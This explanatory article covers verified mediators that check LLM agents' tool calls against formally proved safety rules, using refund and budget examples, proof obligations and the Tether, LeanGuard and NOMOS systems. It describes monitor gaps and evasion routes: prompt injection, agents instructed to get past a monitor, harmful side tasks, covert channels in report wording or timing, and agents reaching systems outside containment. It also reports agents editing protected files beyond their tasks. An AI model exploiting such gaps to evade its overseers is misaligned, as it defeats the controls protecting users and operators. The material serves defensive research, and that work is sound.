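# Verified mediators between language models and executing systems

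## What a verified mediator is and what it is built from

A verified mediator is a program that stands between a language model and the systems the model can act on, such as a payment service or a customer database. The model can only propose actions, and the mediator decides which ones go ahead. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that no action the mediator approves can break a stated set of safety rules. The design applies the reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security, to language models. Several research groups published systems of this kind in 2026.

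### A refund, from proposal to record

A customer writes to an online shop that part of her $750 order arrived broken, and asks for her money back. A language-model agent answers her. An agent is a language model that can use tools to act as well as write text, and this one can look up orders and pay refunds. To act, the model emits a tool call, a piece of structured data that names an operation and its arguments. The developer documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, includes a test case with such a call, for order 12346, with amount 750 and reason "Defective product". With a mediator in place, this call is only a proposal, and no money has moved.

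Suppose the shop allows refunds of at most $500 each, only on the customer's own order and only after she has confirmed the amount. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator, LeanGuard, that would handle the call roughly as follows. The software around the model intercepts the call before it reaches the payment tool and treats its contents as untrusted. It takes the facts needed for the decision from the shop's own database: whose order this is, how much she paid and how much she has already been refunded. It ignores any note in the call saying that the customer has agreed, because confirmation has to come from a screen outside the model's control. The mediator then checks the proposal against its rules, finds that $750 is above the limit, refuses the refund and returns the name of the rule that failed.

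Suppose the customer settles for $450, the price of the broken part, and confirms. The model proposes again and the mediator approves. The mediator enters the approved call in a journal before the payment tool runs, so if the connection drops and nobody knows whether the money went out, the entry is already there and the mediator refuses a repeat. The mediator in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) follows a similar order: an approved attempt uses up its allowance before the tool runs, a failure does not restore the allowance, and a refusal leaves the security records unchanged.

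The state of the system is everything that such a decision can depend on or change, here the price paid and the refunds so far. The policy is the set of rules the mediator uses to approve or refuse actions, such as "at most $500 per refund". A safety invariant is a statement about the state that must hold at the start and after every approved action. For the shop, it could be that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. A policy can allow actions that break the invariant. For example, two refunds of $450 on the $750 order each respect the $500 limit, but together they total $900, which is more than the customer paid.

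A specification is the formal statement of what to prove, including a model of the system. For the shop, it would represent price and refunds as numbers, describe how an approved refund changes them, and state the invariant as an inequality.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the safety claim to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily reliable. The order database is part of this base. If it reports a price of $7,500 when the customer paid $750, the mediator will approve refunds far above what she paid, even though every theorem about the mediator is still true. Shivakumar and colleagues explicitly list what they trust in Agenra. Its decision core consists of code and proofs written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. They still rely on the Python code that translates policies and carries data to the core,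 on Lean's compiler and runtime, and on the tools doing only what their declarations state.

### Why the check sits outside the model

One could instead train the model to respect the refund limit, or write the limit into its instructions. Both may help, but there is no proof that a trained model will obey a rule on every input. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to language models planning by statistical pattern matching rather than sound inference, so a plan can read well and still put data access before authentication. They reviewed 38 studies and found no system with a formal guarantee for an agent's plan as a whole.

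The mediator is a short, ordinary program, so people can prove theorems about it. The LeanGuard policies for three customer-service domains (retail, airline and telecom) contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. When Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on these domains without the mediator, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the mediator, they carried out none. That zero is nearly true by definition, because the mediator enforces the same policy that defines a violation. The 33 is more informative, but it comes from compact models of at most 27 billion parameters and doesn't measure how often the strongest models would break the same rules.

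Checking from outside also has a limitation, because the guarantee covers what the agent executes, not its reasoning or the text it writes. If the mediator refuses a refund, the model can still send the customer a message that the money is on its way, unless messages to customers also count as actions that need approval.

Researchers made the same separation earlier in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a "shield" next to the learner, which they compute beforehand from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. One of their sample specifications, that the water in a tank never falls below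 one litre, is an invariant in the sense above. Another, that a valve stays open for at least three seconds once opened, requires some memory.

Their argument for the design applies here almost unchanged. A learner may be too complex to analyse, but the safety specification is often manageable, and the shield's guarantee does not depend on how the learner works. They also point out that a check on the present state can come too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which no later action can prevent the fall. Refunds are an easier case, because refusing the next one always leaves the total unchanged. Recent research on shields includes *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

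### The three demands on a reference monitor

The older ancestor comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who could not be stopped by keeping outsiders out, because they were authorized to use the machine and could write programs to reach data they had no right to see. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson called the software part of this mechanism the security kernel.

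He set three demands, each with a reason:

- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it. A check that the user can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases, and no basis for certifying the system.

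Anderson applied these demands to the HIS 635, a computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the first demand failed. If we treat the operating system itself as the monitor, the third demand fails, because the monitor then has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

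In the shop example, the language model takes the place of the malicious user. The model need not be malicious itself, since somebody can plant instructions in a document it reads. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore aim to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. "Always invoked" now means that every route to the payment service goes through the mediator. The proofs usually assume this condition, called complete mediation, and do not establish it. "Tamper-proof" means that the agent cannot edit the policy or the journal. The mediator can realistically be verified because it is small.

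### Testing, proof and the programs that check proofs

Anderson's panel had a low opinion of testing security by attack. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" that tried to break into its systems. Such a team can reveal a flaw by breaking in, but its failure doesn't show that the system is secure, because undiscovered flaws may remain.

Ordinary tests have the same limitation. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that refunds are limited to $500 or less, but the rule printed beneath it, in AWS's policy language Cedar, permits an amount `< 500`. Tests with $750 and $200 give the expected refusal and approval, and only a refund of exactly $500 exposes the difference. A proof covers all amounts, so an attempt to prove that the rule permits every refund of $500 or less would fail at $500. However, if someone had copied `< 500` into the specification, the proof would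 succeed despite the error.

Proofs also cover more cases than any test suite could run. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history of events, their evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the policy's formal meaning.

Two main kinds of program do this work. A proof checker receives a finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. It does not search for anything. In Lean the checker is the kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions of Lean's logic. An SMT solver, such as Z3, receives a formula without a proof. It searches for values that make the formula true, and reports that it found some, that none exist, or that it could not decide.

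A solver can prove a claim by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists. Let P be the price of an order, R the refunds so far and A the proposed amount, none of them negative, and suppose the mediator approves whenever A ≤ P. The solver then searches for numbers with R ≤ P, A ≤ P and R + A > P. The double refund from before, with P = 750, R = 450 and A = 450, meets all three conditions. If the mediator's test is changed to R + A ≤ P, a counterexample would have to satisfy both R + A ≤ P and R + A > P. No numbers do, so when the solver reports that there is no counterexample, it has proved that an approved refund keeps the invariant.

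The solver saves people from writing proofs, but they have to trust a large search program unless it also outputs a proof that a checker can verify. On some problems, it is also fast enough to check actions while the agent is running. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a solver examines each proposed action before execution, whereas LeanGuard's proofs are complete before the agent starts and no call needs a new one. Checkers are smaller than solvers, but they can also have bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July record a fix for a kernel flaw through which a malicious program could get any theorem, even a false one, past the checker.

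### Why an untrusted party may write the proof

The checker goes through every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. Necula and Lee applied this to operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Users wanted to run packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, inside the operating system, where a faulty program can do great damage. In their scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a filter attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The system checks the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then runs the filter without further checks.

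Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains why this is safe. The receiver has to trust only its own safety policy and a simple proof checker. If an attacker alters the code or the proof in transit, validation usually fails because the two no longer match. If validation still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof.

Language models that aren't trusted to issue refunds on their own can still help verify the program that supervises them, because their proofs can be checked. In *Tether* (2026), a language model tries either to prove that a policy keeps its invariants or to find a sequence of actions that breaks them. Lean checks the result, so a bad proof wastes some time but does no harm.

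The permission covers only the proof. Someone trusted has to write the theorem, or at least review it, because an untrusted author could otherwise supply a valid proof of a theorem too weak to matter. The axioms also need checking, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, Koomullil (2026) explains that the kernel accepts `sorry` as an axiom from which anything follows. His remedy is to list every axiom a finished proof depends on and reject the proof if the list goes beyond Lean's three standard ones. LeanGuard's verification script makes a similar check.

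### Four designs that resemble it

Format validation checks that a call has the right shape: a known operation, all the required fields, a number where a number belongs. The $750 refund passes this check. Sankar and colleagues stress that a well-formed action is not necessarily a permitted one, and their counts support this. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in the customer-service tests, 551 were badly formed or used tools the agent did not have. The other two thirds or so were well-formed but were stopped for other reasons, such as coming before the customer had confirmed or concerning someone else's order.

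A second language model acting as judge can check more than form, and it can cover rules that nobody has formalized. Sankar and colleagues used one for that purpose when they measured results. But the judge is also a trained model, so it provides no proof either. They warn that their judge could miss evidence that the mediator checks, and that some of the episodes it graded were its own. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the mediator and 5.6% with it. The remaining 5.6% may be real breaches of rules outside the formal policy or mistakes by the judge, and the figure does not show which.

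Policy engines are much more similar to verified mediators. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts the agent's requests to tools and evaluates each one against Cedar rules. A verified mediator can look exactly like this from outside, but it differs in what has been proved about the program. For example, if a rule refuses refunds on orders flagged for fraud and the flag is missing from the database, a carelessly written engine may treat the order as not flagged and approve the refund. LeanGuard refuses when a fact it needs is missing, and its proofs cover that behaviour.

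Koomullil notes that AWS has verified the Cedar language in Lean. But a proof that the engine evaluates every rule correctly doesn't fix the mismatch between `< 500` and "$500 or less", because that error is in the rule. The term "verifier mediation" can also mislead. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) uses it to mean evaluating tool calls against predefined policies before execution, whether or not anyone has proved anything about the evaluator.

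A sandbox, finally, confines a program to certain files and network addresses. If it lets the agent connect to the payment service at all, it allows a $40,000 refund as well as a $40 one. A mediator can distinguish between them, but only for calls that reach it. In Agenra, the barrier that keeps the agent from changing the policy or issuing its own approvals lies inside a running Python process, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in that process might bypass the mediator, and preventing that is the sandbox's role.

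## The boundary: typed proposals, trusted facts and complete mediation

The test R + A ≤ P provably keeps the refunds on an order within its price, but the proof covers only a formal model. Protecting real money requires three further conditions. Each proposal must have a fixed type, so that A is always an amount. P and R must come from the shop's own records and still be correct when the money goes out. No refund may reach the payment service except through the mediator. Proofs about mediators usually assume these conditions, so whoever deploys the mediator has to ensure them by other means.

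### Turning text into a proposal

A language model produces text, even when the text looks like a function call, so a parser has to turn it into a proposal before the mediator can decide anything. For the shop, the proposal type could allow two operations: `lookup`, which takes an order number, and `refund`, which takes an order number and a positive whole number of cents. If the model writes "about half" as the amount, leaves out the order number or invents a `refund_all` operation, the parser produces no proposal. There is then nothing to check against the policy, the state doesn't change, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

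The parser shouldn't guess what the model meant, and the tool must interpret the text the same way the parser does. Suppose a call contains the amount twice, first as $40 and then as $40,000. If the mediator's parser keeps the first value and the payment service keeps the last, the mediator approves $40 and the service pays $40,000. The mediator can prevent this by writing a new call from the parsed value and sending that to the service instead of the model's original text.

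The type also guarantees assumptions that the proof depends on, such as the refund proof's assumption that no amount is negative. Suppose the parser accepts a minus sign, and the agent proposes a refund of −$450 on the $750 order after the customer has already received $450. The test passes, because 450 − 450 ≤ 750, and the mediator lowers its total of past refunds to zero. If the payment service ignores negative refunds, the customer keeps her $450 and can now receive another $750. The shop can therefore pay out $1,200 even though the total in the model never exceeds the price. A type that contains only positive amounts makes the negative refund impossible to express.

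The rules also have to match the type. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to translate written policies into rules for tool calls. For an airline, 8 of the 79 candidate rules depended on an argument that their tool does not accept. In one version of the system, a prohibition whose argument is missing counts as "not violated", so the rule never blocks anything. Comparing the rule with the tool's list of arguments finds the mistake without a prover or a solver. In the Slack tests of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, correcting one such rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 runs to none. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the replacement rule was broader than the original and refused much legitimate work.

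### Narrow operations and general commands

The specification can state exactly what an approved `refund` call does: it changes R to R + A and nothing else. Suppose the agent also had a third operation, `run`, whose argument is any command for the computer's shell, the program that carries out text commands. Proposals would still parse and have the right type, but that type would exclude almost nothing, and the specification could no longer state what a call does. For example, `python report.py` runs whatever program `report.py` contains at that moment, and the agent may have written that file a minute earlier.

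An accurate specification of `run` would have to allow any change to anything the command can reach, so the mediator could not guarantee any useful invariant unless it refused nearly every command. LeanGuard does stop shell commands, because Sankar and colleagues cannot model their effects. A short list of operations barely limits a refund agent, but a coding agent has to run tests, install packages and start scripts that nobody could have listed beforehand.

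No program can analyse every script before it runs and always decide whether it will attempt a forbidden action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) explains why. For any program and input, we can build a tool that simulates the program on that input and attempts a forbidden action exactly when the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden action could therefore tell whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can solve it.

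A cautious analysis is still possible, but it rejects every tool it cannot clear, including many harmless ones. The alternative is to let the tool run and check each effect when the tool attempts it, which does not require predicting what the tool will do later.

### Evidence instead of assertion

A statement in the proposal that the customer has agreed proves only that the model wrote it, so the mediator has to base its decision on facts from trusted sources.

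In Yu and colleagues' NOMOS, facts can enter the mediator's records only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. The mediator also uses up a user's confirmation as soon as it approves an attempt. If a payment then fails, the agent must ask the user again before retrying, because an agent that keeps retrying on its own can drift far from what the user approved.

An incident-response agent in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) follows the same principle. Its model can output only an action from a fixed list and a free-text note that the monitor never receives. Separate application code checks whether an approval exists and is still valid. In the test runs, a missing approval and an outdated one each blocked a destructive repair. The test had only four runs, all with one small model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its reliability.

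Missing evidence is harder to handle because the result can depend on how the rule is phrased. In NOMOS, a requirement such as "refund only if the customer has confirmed" blocks the refund when no confirmation is on record, but a prohibition such as the earlier rule on fraud flags allows the refund when the flag is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer requirements to prohibitions for rules about confirmation and authorization. LeanGuard blocks the action under either kind of rule when evidence is missing.

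A tool's result is not automatically trustworthy either. As Shivakumar and colleagues point out, a search tool can work perfectly and still return text that an attacker wrote. They distinguish such text from data that the application has designated as authoritative, such as the address field of a company directory. The FORGE monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a similar distinction to individual arguments. When an action might send out untrusted data, FORGE requires every destination to come from the user's request, a record the operator maintains or another trusted source.

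Such rules also block legitimate work. One NOMOS rule for a bank permits payments only to recipients named by the user or listed in the account's history. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the mediator blocks the payment. In AgentDojo's banking tests, the NOMOS rules reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 ordinary tasks, that drop could be chance. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment it should not have made. The rule allowed it because the recipient was genuinely in the account's history, although that did not show that the user wanted this payment.

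The user's messages need interpretation too. If she writes "fine, I suppose", a person or program must decide whether that counts as consent to a $450 refund. A confirmation screen showing the exact amount avoids this problem. The proofs about LeanGuard do not cover the step from conversation to recorded consent. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

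### When the facts change after the check

Evidence can become outdated between the mediator's check and the tool's action. Suppose the mediator reads that the customer has received no refunds on a $750 order and approves one for $450. Before the money goes out, an employee refunds another $450 over the phone. Both payments go through, and the customer receives $900. The theorem about the mediator still holds because the formal model treats the check and the refund as a single step, so nothing can happen between them.

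Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". To close it, the mediator can take a snapshot of the order and record its revision, a value that changes whenever the relevant data change. It then sends the payment service a request to pay only if the order still has that revision. If the employee has changed the order in the meantime, the service rejects the request and the mediator evaluates the refund again with the new facts. LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to a revision, so a customer's confirmation no longer applies once the order changes. If the payment service can't make payments conditional on a revision, the shop has to lock the order during the refund or send employees' refunds through the same mediator.

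Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem for language-model agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. They tried three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked data had changed, and fusing the check and the use into one tool, which comes closest to the single step in the formal model. Together, the three reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The gap is also common outside benchmarks. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes later work that found it in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

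Rereading the data just before acting isn't always safer. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder, and it does. If the agent then lists the folder again, another file is the largest, and deleting that one also seems to match the request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* adds a rule for this case, under which FORGE refuses the deletion if any listing the agent has received would select a different file.

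### Complete mediation as an assumption about deployment

David and colleagues are unusually explicit about what complete mediation requires. Their agents search a client's computer systems for security holes, so an action that is legitimate on one machine can be a crime on another. A contract states which targets the agent may contact, which kinds of effect it may have, how many requests it may make and where it may send its findings. In their example, the agent may test the subdomains of one client with at most 10,000 web requests. It may fetch pages but not submit data, access local files or start other programs.

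The main theorem covers every finite sequence of effects an agent could propose. The proof builds the record of approved effects one step at a time. An empty record satisfies the contract. If the record satisfies the contract so far, a refusal leaves it unchanged, and an approval adds only an effect that has passed the check. No step of the proof depends on the model, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

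However, the record contains only effects that reached the monitor. To get from the record to the real world, David and colleagues add an Effect Observability Assumption: every effect of the agent is a network, file or process event, and the monitor checks each of these events before it happens. For a deployment, they turn this into three obligations:

- Every real effect has an event that describes it correctly.
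- Every event reaches the monitor before the effect takes place, and a refused effect cannot go ahead.
- The events list every disclosure of information that the operator wants to control.

Lean does not check any of these. They are facts about an installation, and an engineer has to establish them there.

Encrypted web traffic can make this difficult. A monitor inside the operating system can read the address that a program contacts, but encryption hides whether the program is fetching a page or submitting data. A contract that permits only fetching therefore needs a monitor that checks requests before they are encrypted, for example in the tool itself. Redirects are a separate problem, because the client's website may answer a permitted request by redirecting the agent to a domain outside the contract. David and colleagues treat the follow-up request as a new event, which the monitor refuses.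 But many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so a monitor that checks only the agent's original call would miss the second request.

The contract can limit where the agent sends a message, but the events do not include the message's content, and the contract has no rules about timing. An agent could therefore still pass on information in the wording of a permitted report or in the pauses between requests. Tools that the agent acquires during its work are another risk. If one of them has its own route to the network, the theorem no longer applies to the system. David and colleagues therefore want such tools in a sandbox that forces all their effects through the monitor.

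Research on verified mediators commonly assumes complete mediation. *Containment Verification* (2026), for example, presents machine-checked proofs that rely on the unproved assumption that every external effect passes through the modelled interface. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents reached outside systems by routes that the containment did not cover.

### Tether: judging a command by what it does

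*Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, describes a monitor for agents that work through the shell. Tether does not try to infer a command's effects from its text. It runs the command in isolation, observes what happens and then decides whether the results become real:

1. Tether places a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read existing files, but all its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
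2. A tracing program records the command's system calls. These are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.
3. Tether translates the system calls and the proxy's records into 11 abstract actions. Five of them concern the network or privileges: sending data, uploading a file, receiving data, downloading to a file, and gaining administrator rights. The other six are reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying and concatenating files.
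4. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Network requests can't wait until the command finishes, because the command may need the reply to continue. The proxy holds each request while the monitor checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it. A forwarded request can't be recalled, even if the command later breaks a rule.

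The translation again gives the monitor a short list of typed actions, even though the agent can issue any command. It isn't exact, because system calls don't show what a program does with data internally. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a real transfer but sometimes blocks harmless work.

To use these observations, the monitor keeps a label for every file, such as Public or Sensitive, and a further label for what the agent itself has read. In the paper's main example, a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, is Sensitive and a status report, `report.txt`, is Public. In simplified form, the policy permits an upload to an outside site only if the file is Public. The agent then issues three commands:

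| Command | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | upload | Public | Permitted |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | copy | Public | Permitted; the label becomes Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | upload | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and last commands are identical, so no rule about the text of a single command could permit one and refuse the other. Copying the inventory through an intermediate file doesn't change the result, because each copy keeps the label. A report copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can upload it.

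Tether's actions are still coarser than the shop's `refund`. They specify a file and a destination but no amount of money, so Tether, like a sandbox, cannot distinguish a small refund from a huge one. An agent with shell and payment access would also need a mediator for refunds.

### What the proofs and tests of Tether cover

The Lean proofs concern sequences of abstract actions. For the policy in their experiments, which has 24 rules, the researchers proved seven invariants for sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never enter the agent's working context if none are there when the run starts. All seven rely on a correct translation from system calls to abstract actions. The researchers tested this translation but did not prove it correct.

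One test generated chains of file operations, carried them out using randomly chosen methods, and compared the monitor's conclusions with the expected ones. In another, the researchers instructed an agent to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version, after the researchers had repaired the gaps. Anderson's objection to tiger teams also applies to this result.

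The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. The agent did an ordinary task in every run and also pursued a harmful side task in some.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

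For comparison, the researchers ran the language-model judge of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same recordings. With its default settings, the judge caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the ordinary ones. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%. Tether caught every harmful run in these recordings, but its overall false-alarm rate of 4.7% was slightly higher than that of the judge given the policy.

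The 100% applies only to runs within Tether's scope, where every action ran in the foreground, was visible to the tracing program and had a counterpart among the abstract actions. The researchers excluded runs that they could not fully replay or whose outside services they could not imitate. They also excluded background processes, database operations and attacks that look normal at the level of files and network connections, such as harmful changes to code that the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require understanding the content, which no monitor of this kind can do. A stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but only by prohibiting all background processes and database access, including for legitimate work.

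The false-alarm rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, partly to avoid blocking ordinary work, and set each task's permissions from its description. The rates could be higher on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the 74 false alarms are debatable. In 50 cases the agent edited a protected file although the task did not ask for it, and in 7 it contacted a host that the task had not declared. The other 17 come from reading sensitive files, for example when a search through the whole disk opens every file. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not react to a refusal, and the results don't show how much work a live agent would complete under Tether.

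The trusted computing base consists of the operating system's kernel, the tracing program, the driver for the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime. The Linux kernel alone is far larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too big to verify. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitated services in the tests, so Tether would need another trusted component to decrypt the rest on the open internet.

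## The safety invariant and the proof obligations

Tether's seven invariants hold for sequences of actions of any length. No computer could check all those sequences one by one, so a proof of this kind shows that the invariant holds at the start and that no single step can break it. It therefore holds after any number of steps. The exact statements to be proved are called proof obligations.

### Three obligations and an induction

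Let s₀ be the initial state of the system, and write Inv(s) if the invariant holds in state s. The guard is the condition that the mediator tests before it approves a proposal. Write G(s, p) if proposal p passes the guard in state s, and U(s, p) for the state that follows when the mediator approves p. The obligations are:

- The initial state satisfies the invariant: Inv(s₀).
- Every approval keeps the invariant: for every state s and every proposal p, if Inv(s) and G(s, p), then Inv(U(s, p)).
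- A refusal has no effect: if p fails the guard in state s, the state remains s and no request goes out to another system.

Suppose all three hold and a language model makes any series of proposals. The invariant holds in s₀. If it holds after k proposals, the next proposal either passes the guard and preserves the invariant, or fails and leaves the state unchanged. The invariant therefore holds after k + 1 proposals and, by induction, after any number of them.

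The obligation about approvals covers every proposal the type can express, including unlikely or malicious ones, so this proof, like that of David and colleagues, does not depend on the language model.

The obligation about refusals covers effects as well as records. A mediator that sent each payment before checking it could leave its records unchanged whenever it refused. The invariant on the records would hold even though the refused payment had already been sent. The formal model therefore has to include the requests the mediator sends.

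*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* gives a pen-and-paper proof by the same induction for an agent treated as a superhuman adversary. At runtime, a solver receives the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules, and the action goes ahead if some assignment of values satisfies them all. This is the reverse of a search for counterexamples, and it is safe only if the formula fixes every relevant value. If the amount of a payment were left open, the solver could pick 1, find no conflict and approve the payment. The design avoids this by copying the proposal's parameters into the formula as constants.

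### A budget of 100

An agent pays suppliers from a company account and may spend at most 100 in total. The mediator dispatches a payment by sending a request to the payment service, which later confirms that the money has left. Let a be the amount of a proposed payment and C the sum of all confirmed payments. The company wants C ≤ 100 at all times.

A per-call limit, such as a ≤ 60, does not preserve the invariant, because the agent can pay 60 twice. Trying to prove the obligation about approvals exposes the mistake before any money moves. The state C = 60 satisfies the invariant and the proposal a = 60 passes the guard, but the next state, C = 120, violates the invariant.

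The mediator could instead track C, the total of confirmed payments, and allow a payment of a only if C + a ≤ 100. If the formal model treats a payment and its confirmation as one step, this guard is provably correct, because the new total is C + a, which the guard has just checked. In operation, the guard fails because confirmation comes after dispatch. Suppose the agent proposes a payment of 60 and the mediator dispatches it. If the agent proposes another payment of 50 before the first is confirmed, C is still 0, so the mediator checks 0 + 50 ≤ 100 and dispatches that payment too. Once the service has confirmed both, 110 has left the account.

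A more faithful model treats confirmations as separate steps. The mediator can't refuse a confirmation, since the money has already gone, so the obligations have to cover every step of the outside world as well as every proposal. In this model, the proof that C ≤ 100 always holds correctly fails. If C = 60 and a payment of 50 is pending, the invariant holds, but confirming the payment raises C to 110.

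The same thing can happen when two agents act at the same time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 budget from which one agent spends $45,000 and another $60,000. Each payment fits the budget, but together they exceed it, and each agent sees only its own part of the state. Database researchers call this "write skew". In Sterling's design, the agents can only make proposals, and a single program that sees the whole state decides on them. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose.

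For the payment mediator, the repair is to reserve money at dispatch. Let H be the sum held for payments that the mediator has dispatched and the service has not confirmed. The guard becomes C + H + a ≤ 100, and an approval adds a to H before the request goes out. While the first 60 is pending, the three guards decide as follows:

| Guard | Next proposal | Decision | Total after all confirmations |
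|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 60 | 60 | approved | 120 |
| C + a ≤ 100 | 50 | approved | 110 |
| C + H + a ≤ 100 | 50 | refused | 60 |
| C + H + a ≤ 100 | 40 | approved | 100 |

The invariant for the repaired mediator is C + H ≤ 100. Both numbers start at 0. An approval raises the sum to C + H + a, which the guard limits to 100. A confirmation moves a from H to C and leaves the sum unchanged. A refusal changes neither number, and neither does a failed payment if the mediator keeps the reservation, as Agenra does.

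The proof bounds C + H, although the company only cares about C, because this induction can't prove C ≤ 100 alone, even for the repaired mediator. The obligations cover every state that satisfies the invariant, and C = 60 with 50 pending satisfies C ≤ 100. The repaired mediator never reaches that state, but the proof would still have to cover it, and the next confirmation would raise C to 110. The stronger invariant excludes the state. Much of the work in such proofs is finding an invariant that is strong enough that every step preserves it, but still true at the start.

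### Holding the reservation

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for long-lived agents, separates a preliminary budget check from a reservation. The check rejects an operation that can't fit the budget, but it holds nothing, so another operation can still take the same budget. A reservation records the operation's maximum possible use before dispatch and keeps that amount unavailable to others. The system releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unknown and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved maximum. Sankar and colleagues likewise do not return the quota used by a call whose outcome is unknown.

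The mediator must also check and reserve in one uninterrupted step. If two proposals arrive together and the program reads C + H = 0 for both before it reserves anything, it can approve 60 and 50 even though the guard is correct. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of race between agents that share a budget for language model calls. A careless Python version overspent in 30 of 30 runs. A Python counter with a proper lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and change the budget, overspent in none of 30. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of overspending agents from 21 software frameworks. These come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem occurs outside experiments, but not how common it is.

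A refused proposal can sometimes be repaired. If an account has spent 60 of 100 units and the agent proposes spending 70 more, the repair search of Sankar and colleagues can change the amount to 40 when the task allows a smaller one, and it returns the change with a proof that the policy permits it. The search found such a repair for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The running mediator doesn't call this search yet. A repaired call would have to pass the normal check again, since the proof holds only for the state in which the search found the repair.

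### Negative amounts and unexpected charges

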